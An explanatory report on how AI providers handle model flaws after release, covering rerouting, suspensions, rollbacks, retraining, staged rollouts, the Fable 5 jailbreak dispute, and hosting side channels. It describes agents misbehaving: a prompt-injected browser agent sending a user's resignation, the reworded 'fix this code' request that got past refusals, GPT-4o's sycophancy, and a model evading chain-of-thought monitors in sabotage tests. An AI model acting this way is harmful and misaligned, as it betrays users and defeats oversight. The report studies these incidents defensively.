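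It is unclear how often such mistakes occur. OpenAI says it expects "a very small portion of traffic" to be affected and that it may occasionally flag legitimate activity, but it gives no figure for either. Even the exact share of traffic rerouted would not be enough to calculate the error rate without knowing how many of those requests were legitimate. If OpenAI rerouted one request in a thousand, the effect on defenders would be very different if nine-tenths of those requests were legitimate than if a tenth were.

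Requests that the detector misses aren't rerouted. Rerouting also helps only to the extent that the second model is less dangerous, because GPT-5.2 can still help an attacker with any task within its abilities if its own safeguards fail. Telling users about the switch also shows attackers which prompts set off the detector. OpenAI has accepted this risk, and that seems right, because a developer who doesn't know that a weaker model wrote the code may trust it too much.

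OpenAI gave users more choice with its GPT-5.6 models. If a request needs an extra safety check, Codex displays a message and the user can wait. In some cases, the user can instead retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI says Codex will not silently switch models through this control.

A provider can also reroute people to a model that should serve them better. In September 2025, OpenAI did this by sending sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. If a conversation is wrongly flagged as sensitive, the user presumably waits longer and loses their choice of model, which is less serious than being moved to a less capable model.

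### Switching off features and restricting accounts

If attackers learn to hijack a model's web browsing, the provider can switch browsing off and leave ordinary chat running. This stops the attack before anyone knows why it works, and it doesn't require a way to detect the attack. However, all users lose browsing, including the great majority who weren't being attacked, and the weakness is still there when the provider switches browsing back on.

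Providers can withhold a feature at launch more easily than they can remove it once people depend on it. According to Fortune (2026), when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to paying ChatGPT users, it held back full API access, which would have let people automate the model at scale.

Account restrictions affect fewer people. OpenAI's suspensions for suspicious cybersecurity activity apply to API models with High or Critical capability (Critical is the higher level). A suspended customer's requests return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI suspends a single end user only after human review and warnings, so this can be slower than a classifier. Customers who think OpenAI made a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

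Some organisations have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not keep the content of their requests. OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from these organisations, sometimes partway through an answer. It probably does this because it has much less to review afterwards.

Some restrictions are milder. After a run of risky cybersecurity or biology requests, OpenAI may apply extra checks to every request from that account to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, the more capable models in that family, even requests about other topics. These checks are temporary, but OpenAI sets no fixed duration because new risky activity extends them.

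Restricting an account doesn't repair the model. A suspended attacker may open another account or pass the technique to someone else, so account restrictions work best alongside a fix that applies to all users. Providers can also restrict the wrong person. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes facing enforcement while building a tool to export account records from their own platform. The post gives only the developer's side, but such a mistake would be understandable, because code that copies large numbers of customer records can look a lot like data theft.

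### Rolling back to an earlier version

In April 2025, OpenAI took about 24 hours to return all users to an earlier, better-behaved version of GPT-4o. OpenAI says it needed the time to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the earlier version first, overnight, and that paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

The public had already been using the older version, so its behaviour was at least familiar. This gave it a considerable advantage over a new repair, which might have had faults of its own. But going back to it removed the whole update, including changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent information. OpenAI could restore those changes only in a later release.

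A rollback also helps only if the fault is new. Prompt injection affects every earlier version of a model, so there is no safe version to go back to. The provider has to train a new version or change the system around the model.

### Retraining and replacing the weights

In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had retrained the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser, after its own automated testing uncovered a new class of prompt injection attacks. The agent reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, and any email or website it opens may contain a prompt injection.

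OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes tests in which a language model acted as the attacker and wrote a malicious instruction. A simulator ran the browser agent against the instruction and returned the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker used these to revise the instruction, repeating the process several times before producing a final version. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which made it more likely to use approaches that had succeeded before. The attacker had an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see the agent's full reasoning.

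In one attack it found, the user's inbox contains a malicious email. The user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While drafting it, the agent reads the email, treats its instructions as authoritative and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. Other attacks unfolded over tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in external reports.

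OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that defeated it, gave the new weights to all Atlas users and strengthened the safeguards around the model. Because OpenAI makes both the model and the browser, no integrator had to change a model name. The case shows that a provider can replace an agent's weights for every user. It is much weaker evidence of how well or how quickly the fix worked, because OpenAI did not publish the attacks' success rates before and after the fix, or the time from discovery to release.

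OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that with this later model, the share of attacks that failed in OpenAI's tests of prompt injection through third-party material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The share that succeeded therefore fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Someone who sent a thousand similar attacks could still expect about two to succeed. OpenAI generated the attacks with its own automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, and trained Astra using the same approach, so attackers with different methods may do better.

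OpenAI, like David C, doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that outside experts called the risk "a feature not a bug". A provider will therefore probably have to repeat the retraining for as long as it offers the agent, and each round may introduce a new fault.

### Withdrawing the model

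If none of these measures makes a model safe enough, the provider can stop serving it, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. This ends misuse through the provider's servers even when nobody yet understands the flaw. But it can't recall anything the model has already written, and users may move to another model with its own weaknesses.

Providers also withdraw models routinely. By June 2026, OpenAI had removed GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex from Codex for people using it through a ChatGPT subscription. In *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, a thread on the company's forum, one subscriber objected that the newer models made more mistakes and used more tokens. Withdrawals also affect rerouting, because a rule that sends risky requests to GPT-5.2 needs a new destination once that model is withdrawn.

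### Staged rollout

Fixes can introduce new faults, which providers try to catch before they reach every user. In a staged rollout, the provider gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results with those from the old version. It expands the release if the results look good and reverses it if they do not. The comparison is called an A/B test when the provider assigns users to the two versions at random.

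A small test can miss rare faults because too few of them occur. If the old model endorses a dangerous decision in one conversation out of 100,000 and an update triples that rate, the provider would expect about three cases in a test of 100,000 conversations, instead of one. But the old model would produce three or more by chance about 8% of the time, so three cases would be weak evidence of a problem. Across 10 million conversations, the provider would expect 300 cases instead of 100, an unmistakable increase. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the provider can recognise every case.

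GPT-4o's sycophancy was common enough for users to notice within days, but OpenAI's tests were not designed to look for it. OpenAI had tested the update with automated evaluations of abilities such as mathematics and coding, and experts had talked to the model. Safety evaluations, which could block a release, concentrated on harm by malicious users. In an A/B test with a small number of users, OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their patterns of use.

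The good A/B test results were part of the problem, because people often like being agreed with and a test of what they like can count sycophancy as an improvement. The update had also added the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training as a reward, so OpenAI was in effect partly testing the model on what it had trained it to do. OpenAI now believes that the update's changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

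Some of the expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and the company decided to trust the favourable numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI expanded the update from its first users to all users in about a day, then did most of its monitoring over the next two days. Limiting the update to 5% of traffic for a week would have exposed far fewer people, but it might still have ended in a full release because the measures OpenAI was watching would have continued to look good. A closer look at how the model behaved in use finally revealed the fault, and providers can do that at any stage if they know what to look for.

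In its first account, which VentureBeat dates to 29 April, OpenAI mainly blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had called that account "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, published on 2 May, and compared it that day to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). In the second account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, and to consider an earlier trial with volunteers. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

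### Current practice for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI combined most of these measures when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra is the first model the company has rated Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI first gave Astra-based models to its own staff. It required the models to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model stays within the limits set for it, and then restricted their use for an initial period before making them more widely available inside the company as coding agents. The public release started on 3 September with a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, and paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says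 as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Choosing the first users limits who can misuse the model early on, but it is less useful for finding faults like GPT-4o's, because selected organisations probably don't use a model the way the general public does.

OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can adjust what it refuses, and Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity help to accounts that seem higher-risk. This achieves some of what rerouting does without a second model. Retraining also improved the refusals. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past the model's own training, so the classifiers and account checks are still necessary.

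Another safeguard covers actions the model takes on its own initiative. Whenever Astra uses tools, a system of classifiers checks its reasoning and actions and automatically stops anything that looks unauthorised. Users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and let the task continue, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

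The monitor relies partly on Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks without being caught, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. This doesn't mean that Astra hides its intentions in normal use, since in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But OpenAI can repair the monitor centrally only if Astra's reasoning or actions still contain something the monitor can detect.

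## From a reported jailbreak to a fix for everyone

A provider can use these measures only against flaws it knows about, and it often learns of a jailbreak from someone outside the company. Before the provider can protect all its users, its staff must reproduce the jailbreak, judge how serious it is, decide whether to apply a stopgap, and build and test a repair. Anthropic went through these steps with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, while a US government order kept the model offline.

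### The steps before a release

Software companies commonly take reports of security flaws from researchers through the platform HackerOne. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 when the model returned. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company was also setting up a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock. Some reports need no further work. For example, Anthropic does not want to prevent people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, because the company publishes those prompts itself.

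Staff then try to reproduce the result. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they have to run it repeatedly to learn how often the technique works. They also need to try the same task on other models, because a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new if any free model would produce the same output. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says this allows the company to research and mitigate jailbreaks. Staff can presumably use those records to check whether anyone used a technique before it was reported.

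The more severe a jailbreak is, the less time users can wait for a proper fix. In the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. For example, it could reroute requests or suspend accounts. These measures can be crude because the provider means to remove them soon. The proper fix has to distinguish the reported behaviour from harmless requests that resemble it, so staff need examples of both to build and test it.

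Releasing the fix is the easy part if it is a classifier, because the provider installs it on its own servers, where it also protects applications pinned to a particular model version. For Fable 5, however, Anthropic also needed the government's permission.

### The order to suspend Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and set its classifiers with a larger safety margin than at any earlier launch, so they blocked many requests that were probably harmless.

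Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud platform. Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on Thursday 11 June, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, a summary of reports from several American outlets. One of Politico's sources said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon told Fortune that it doesn't share details of such discussions.

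Accounts of the next day conflict. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the government suddenly gave the company 90 minutes and had not told it of any national security threat beforehand. Both accounts could be partly true if the two sides had been discussing the jailbreak for a day before officials set a deadline.

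At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Export controls can apply inside the country because US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

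This was the most drastic stopgap a provider has, and Anthropic used it to comply with the order, not because it had judged the jailbreak severe enough. According to Anthropic, the letter contained no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company had to work from a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It objected that if governments applied the same standard to every provider, nobody could release a new frontier model.

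Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of using the same jailbreak, although it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this and said White House officials had never raised Chinese access in their conversations with the company. If the suspicion was correct, it strengthened the case for acting quickly.

### What the Amazon researchers had found

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme and now runs a security company. She published her assessment on 14 June in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read the report.

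By Moussouris's account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the patches. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Moussouris found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. In her own article, she denied that such requests bypass a guardrail at all.

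Anthropic's first statement mentioned only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, the company added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. This may be the same code as the test scripts Moussouris described, even though it sounds more serious, because a script that checks whether a patch stops an attack often has to attempt the attack.

To judge the severity, Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tested whether eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration, and all eight could. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos. Moussouris agreed that other frontier models would find the same bugs,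 although she does not describe running a comparison herself.

This comparison is good evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers little help, but weaker evidence about what the technique could produce. Known and planted vulnerabilities can reveal that a safeguard failed, but not how hard a vulnerability Fable 5 would have found if given the same request on unexamined code. The results from Haiku would not have done much to reassure a government worried about that possibility.

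### The repaired classifier and the return

More than a hundred security experts asked the government to reverse the order, according to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a fix. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the company had earlier rerouted some risky prompts to a less advanced model as a stopgap, but does not say when. For the lasting fix, Anthropic trained an improved safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. If the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

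Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may provide information, but without enough detail to help an attacker. The company also says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It does not say how much more often, or how many attempts and variations of the technique the 99% figure covers.

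The government partly reversed the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day on its own services, including Claude.ai, its coding tool Claude Code and its API. Customers on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry had to wait longer. Anthropic promised to restore their access as quickly as possible, and *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that this was still under way.

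Outside sources confirm some of this account. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that his department had withdrawn the controls after an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the two models now presented, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that controlled technology reaches people who are not supposed to have it. Lutnick also said the department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. So the government did review the model, but neither statement gives a figure for the classifier's accuracy, and the 99% figure is Anthropic's own.

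The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models, did the technical testing. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and because it covers both sets of safeguards, it doesn't show that the new ones are better.

The approval also came with conditions. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman also quote a passage reserving the department's right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. A future jailbreak could therefore lead to Fable 5 going offline again, even if Anthropic could block the jailbreak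 within hours.

### How much of the delay was engineering

The directive was withdrawn after 18 days, and users got Fable 5 back on the nineteenth day. Anthropic could not lawfully restore general access until the Commerce Department allowed it or the company could tell American users from foreign ones. It has not said when the new classifier was ready, so the length of the outage does not show how long the repair took. Sangfor's 16-hour updates suggest that a provider can retrain a guardrail much faster, although Sangfor's guardrail was smaller and needed no government approval.

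At most, the dates show that Anthropic could build and test the repair within about two and a half weeks. Checking nationality would have been a separate project. Techzine reported that Anthropic was preparing to verify users' identities, presumably to comply with the controls. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

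The treatment of Mythos 5 also suggests that the legal process set the timetable. The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 four days before it cleared Fable 5, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Officials evidently cared about who would use the model as well as what it would refuse, and a better classifier can address only what it refuses.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

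Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad the Amazon finding was. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels. CJS-0 covers findings that are merely informational, and severity then rises through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

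| Axis | Question | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth of capability gain | On how many targets and types of attack does it work? | It works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many |
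| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The first and third axes are easy to confuse. Capability gain concerns expertise in cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that takes great skill to carry out but produces only beginner's malware would not score high on either axis. One that takes just as much skill but produces an exploit few human experts could write would score high on capability gain but not on ease of weaponization.

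The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

Assessors can raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic gives several reasons for raising it. A narrow, unreliable technique might reveal a critical vulnerability in software that millions of people use. A jailbreak might exploit a fundamental capability of the model and so be impossible to repair soon. Or it might combine with other unrepaired jailbreaks to do more damage than any of them could alone. The ban on lowering the level stops a provider from arguing down an inconvenient result. It does less to stop a provider from choosing low scores on the axes, which a provider has an interest in doing when it grades its own model. Publishing the reasons for each score or adding a second assessor from outside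 the company would help.

Anthropic's appendix illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging component used by a vast amount of Java software. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines three cases in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell. Two are set in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find it. The jailbreak would then give attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere, so it receives a more serious rating. In the third case, a present-day model does essentially the same thing, but every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

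The same reasoning would give the Amazon finding a very low rating, because if every weaker model that Anthropic tried could produce the same results, the capability gain is zero or close to it. The rating would be low even though the technique is about as easy to discover as a jailbreak can be, since the request is short, uses ordinary words and has been printed in newspapers. An official who thought the technique would also work on much harder vulnerabilities could reasonably have scored it higher. Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which its main defence was that other models could do the same, so it is not surprising that capability gain can outweigh every other factor.

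Judging a jailbreak by what it adds to other available tools also creates a problem when several providers do it. Suppose three hosted models all have a jailbreak that exposes the same dangerous ability. Each provider can correctly say that its own jailbreak adds nothing to what the other two offer, so all three can leave it unfixed. Attackers would lose the ability only if all three fixed it. This argument is weaker if an open-weight model has the same ability, because anyone could keep running a copy even after a coordinated fix.

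### Why blocking one technique leaves others open

Anthropic's 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. A different request may still get the same help from the model, because the fix trains a classifier to recognise certain exchanges and doesn't change what the model can do.

The Amazon case shows how hard it is to draw the boundary. Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues but agreed to fix it. Both requests require the same ability, because a model has to find a vulnerability before it can fix it. So do many other programming tasks, such as debugging or translating a program into a more secure language, both of which Anthropic lists as benign uses it wants to allow. A classifier trained on one way of getting the answer may recognise close variations, but it can't cover every way without blocking a good deal of normal programming.

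Peng and colleagues found a similar limit in their rapid-response experiments. Even their best defence protected much less well against altered versions of a jailbreak than against new attacks of the kind it had learned from.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that the classifier would normally block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a range of them. Anthropic classes all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June as minor and says nobody had found a universal one by then. It also says making any model fully resistant is probably impossible, so it wants its own staff and partners to find the worst jailbreaks first.

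Blocking a whole class of requests mostly hurts legitimate users when nearly everyone who sends them is harmless. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask Fable 5 to fix code is planning an attack. If the classifier blocked every such request, it would turn away 9,999 legitimate programmers for each attacker, who could then go to another model. This ratio is invented, but the real one is surely lopsided too, which gives providers a reason to leave some jailbreaks unfixed.

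### Leaving a known jailbreak in place

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories, and these largely determine which jailbreaks it will try to fix. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station, help attackers much more than defenders, and the classifiers should block all of them. High-risk dual uses include developing exploits and penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a system with its owner's permission. Because it is hard to tell from a prompt whether the owner has given permission, Anthropic expects to block these requests too until it has a better way to limit them to people it knows are legitimate.

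Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow many of these requests, but still blocks a large fraction as part of its safety margin. The last category, benign use, includes debugging, installing patches and fixing known vulnerabilities. If a jailbreak only gets Fable 5 to do tasks in these two categories, the attacker gains little, and a fix for the jailbreak would mostly block people Anthropic wants to serve.

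A provider may also want to repair a dangerous jailbreak but have no targeted way to do so, because the jailbreak exploits an ability that the model needs for everything else. The provider then has to rely on monitoring and account restrictions, or withdraw the model until it has a better solution. The lack of a targeted repair counts toward a higher severity rating on the CJS scale.

Anthropic described the Amazon technique as involving only routine defensive work and as a borderline case for the safeguards. Without the export controls, Anthropic might well have left it alone or waited for a more precise fix. Instead, it released a classifier that it knew would block a larger number of harmless coding requests.

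Moussouris had warned in June that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. On 2 July, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that this had happened, because debugging is defenders' daily work and few organisations will ever qualify for Mythos 5. She wanted Anthropic to remove only the guardrails most likely to obstruct defenders and drive up computing costs.

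Her criticism is strongest for difficult bugs. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify every vulnerability in the Amazon report. The repair therefore does little to hinder either defenders or attackers with bugs like those, but it hinders both more with bugs that only Fable 5 can find. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often it stops attackers from finding such bugs and how often it stops defenders from fixing them, and Anthropic has published neither number.

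A provider also has to revisit a decision to leave a jailbreak in place, because the jailbreak's score on the CJS scale could rise even if the provider hasn't changed the model. A secret technique may appear online, or someone may combine it with another that looked equally minor.

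## Repairing security bugs in the hosting service

Anthropic's repair for Fable 5 blocked one technique but left others open. Engineers can often completely remove a bug in the software around a model, but the repair can take days or months and can't undo what happened before it.

### Misrouted replies on Vertex AI

On 23 September 2025, Google discovered that Vertex AI, its cloud platform for running AI models, had been sending some customers replies meant for someone else. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2025), the bug affected a limited number of streamed replies, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them. It occurred with certain models from other companies, including Claude, but not with Google's Gemini models.

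The cause was a mishandled HTTP header. HTTP is the protocol that carries web requests, and a header is a line of information that comes before a request's content. A program with a lot to send can include the header `Expect: 100-continue` and wait for the server to confirm that it will accept the content. The server answers with a short "continue" message, the program sends the content, and the server then sends its final reply.

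Some of Google's internal proxies, the servers that pass requests on to the models, mishandled this header and matched replies to the wrong requests. Google does not describe the exact sequence, but in a simple version, a proxy sends three customers' requests down one connection and matches the replies to them in order. If it treats the "continue" message as the first customer's reply, it gives the first customer's real reply to the second customer and the second customer's to the third. This can happen without an attacker. If the hiring tool had used Claude on Vertex AI, the recruiter might have received a summary of another company's contract while a stranger read the assessment of her candidate.

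Google repaired the affected models in four stages:

| Models | Repaired (Pacific time) | Hours after the first repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 26 September, 00:45 | 0 |
| Open models, including DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss | 28 September, 02:43 | 50 |
| Mistral and AI21 | 28 September, 11:00 | 58 |
| Models that customers had deployed themselves and reached through public endpoints | 28 September, 19:10 | 66 |

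Claude customers therefore waited two to three days after the discovery for a fix, and the last group waited almost three days longer. Google does not explain the separate schedules. GCVE's *CVE-2025-11915* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, refers to fixes for "all proxies in front of impacted models", so Google probably had several sets of proxies to update. Google does not mention a stopgap, such as rejecting requests that contained the header, so some replies may have been misrouted after Google knew about the bug.

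Engineers can be much more certain that this repair works than they can with a repair to a model's behaviour, because they can send requests with the header and check that every reply comes back to the right sender. Google added such tests, along with monitoring and alerts in case the bug returned.

An earlier Vertex AI bulletin, from December 2024, describes a feature that worked as designed but could help someone steal data. Developers could give Gemini a picture or video by putting its web address in the `fileUri` parameter, and Google's server would fetch the file. Some customers used VPC Service Controls, which set a perimeter around a company's cloud systems to stop data from leaving. An attacker already inside the perimeter could write confidential data into a web address and have Google's server request it, which would let whoever ran the website at that address read the data.

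Google Cloud fixed this bug by making the API return an error if a request includes a media file's web address while VPC Service Controls are on. This closes the route completely, and Google told customers they didn't need to do anything. But any customer whose application had been fetching harmless pictures this way presumably had to find another method.

### Reading encrypted replies by their size

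Some leaks come from the way a service sends its replies, even when the code has no mistake in it. Hosted models normally encrypt replies with TLS, the standard protection for web traffic. An eavesdropper on the same Wi-Fi network or at an internet provider can't read the text but can see how large each packet is. With the types of encryption that these services commonly use,

size of encrypted data = size of original data + a constant.

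If the service sends each token in its own packet, the packet sizes reveal the length of every token. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from a reply about Portugal. A packet of length 95 carried "Port" and one of length 93 carried "ug". In both cases the packet length exceeds the token length by 91, so a packet of length 97 would contain a six-character token. A leak like this, through something other than the message itself, is called a side channel.

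Researchers at Ben-Gurion University trained language models to guess a reply from its sequence of token lengths. They reported that under ideal conditions they could reconstruct 29% of an assistant's replies and infer the topic of 55%. Cloudflare, which runs models for customers and also passes requests to other providers, reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied greatly with other prompts and models. It also noted that an eavesdropper cannot check whether a guess is right.

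In March 2024, Cloudflare began adding a string of random length to each piece of a streamed reply, in a new field called "p". In its example, the token " a" comes with 29 characters of padding and " southern" with two. The shorter token now produces the larger packet, so subtracting a constant from the packet's size no longer gives the token's length. Programs read the text from its own field and ignore the padding, so customers did not have to change their code.

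Cloudflare applied the same padding in AI Gateway, a service that relays requests to models from many providers. Integrators using it got the protection even if the model's own provider had done nothing. But the padding covers only traffic from Cloudflare to the customer, so someone who could watch the traffic between the provider and Cloudflare would presumably still see the original sizes.

### The Whisper Leak study

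Padding each token hides its length but does not change when the packets are sent. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could use packet sizes and timing together to identify conversations on one sensitive topic, as a government might do to find people asking about protests. They did not try to reconstruct any text.

They chose the legality of money laundering as a stand-in for such a topic. They used a language model to write 100 versions of the question and sent each one 100 times to 28 hosted models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and added random spaces to every question so that stored answers would not distort the timing. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the encrypted traffic, holding back a fifth of the money-laundering questions for testing.

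The researchers measured precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall, the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier catches. Their main score summarises precision across all levels of recall, and a perfect classifier gets 100%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Sending several tokens at once helped some services but did not reliably protect them. Claude 3 Haiku sent about six tokens at a time, and the classifier still scored 91.2%.

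The software around the model also affected the scores. GPT-4o mini scored 98.6% on OpenAI's own service and 93.4% on Microsoft's, and two other OpenAI models also scored higher on OpenAI's service. A flaw of this kind can therefore be worse on one platform than on another, even with the same model, and each company has to repair its own service.

A real eavesdropper would have to find a few conversations among a great many. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a case with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could identify a fifth of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms.

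The test was too small to establish that. For OpenAI's o1-mini, projected precision is 100% if the eavesdropper catches 20% of the target conversations but only 10.5% at 50%. A single false alarm among 2,343 ordinary questions, a fifth of the Quora set, would account for the drop:

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,343) ≈ 10.5%.

The 100% therefore seems to mean that the classifier made no mistakes on about 2,300 questions. It could still make several mistakes in every 10,000 conversations, enough for false alarms to outnumber correct ones. The researchers warn that the projection goes beyond their test data and recommend interpreting it conservatively. But their classifiers kept improving with more training data, and a government could collect far more than they did.

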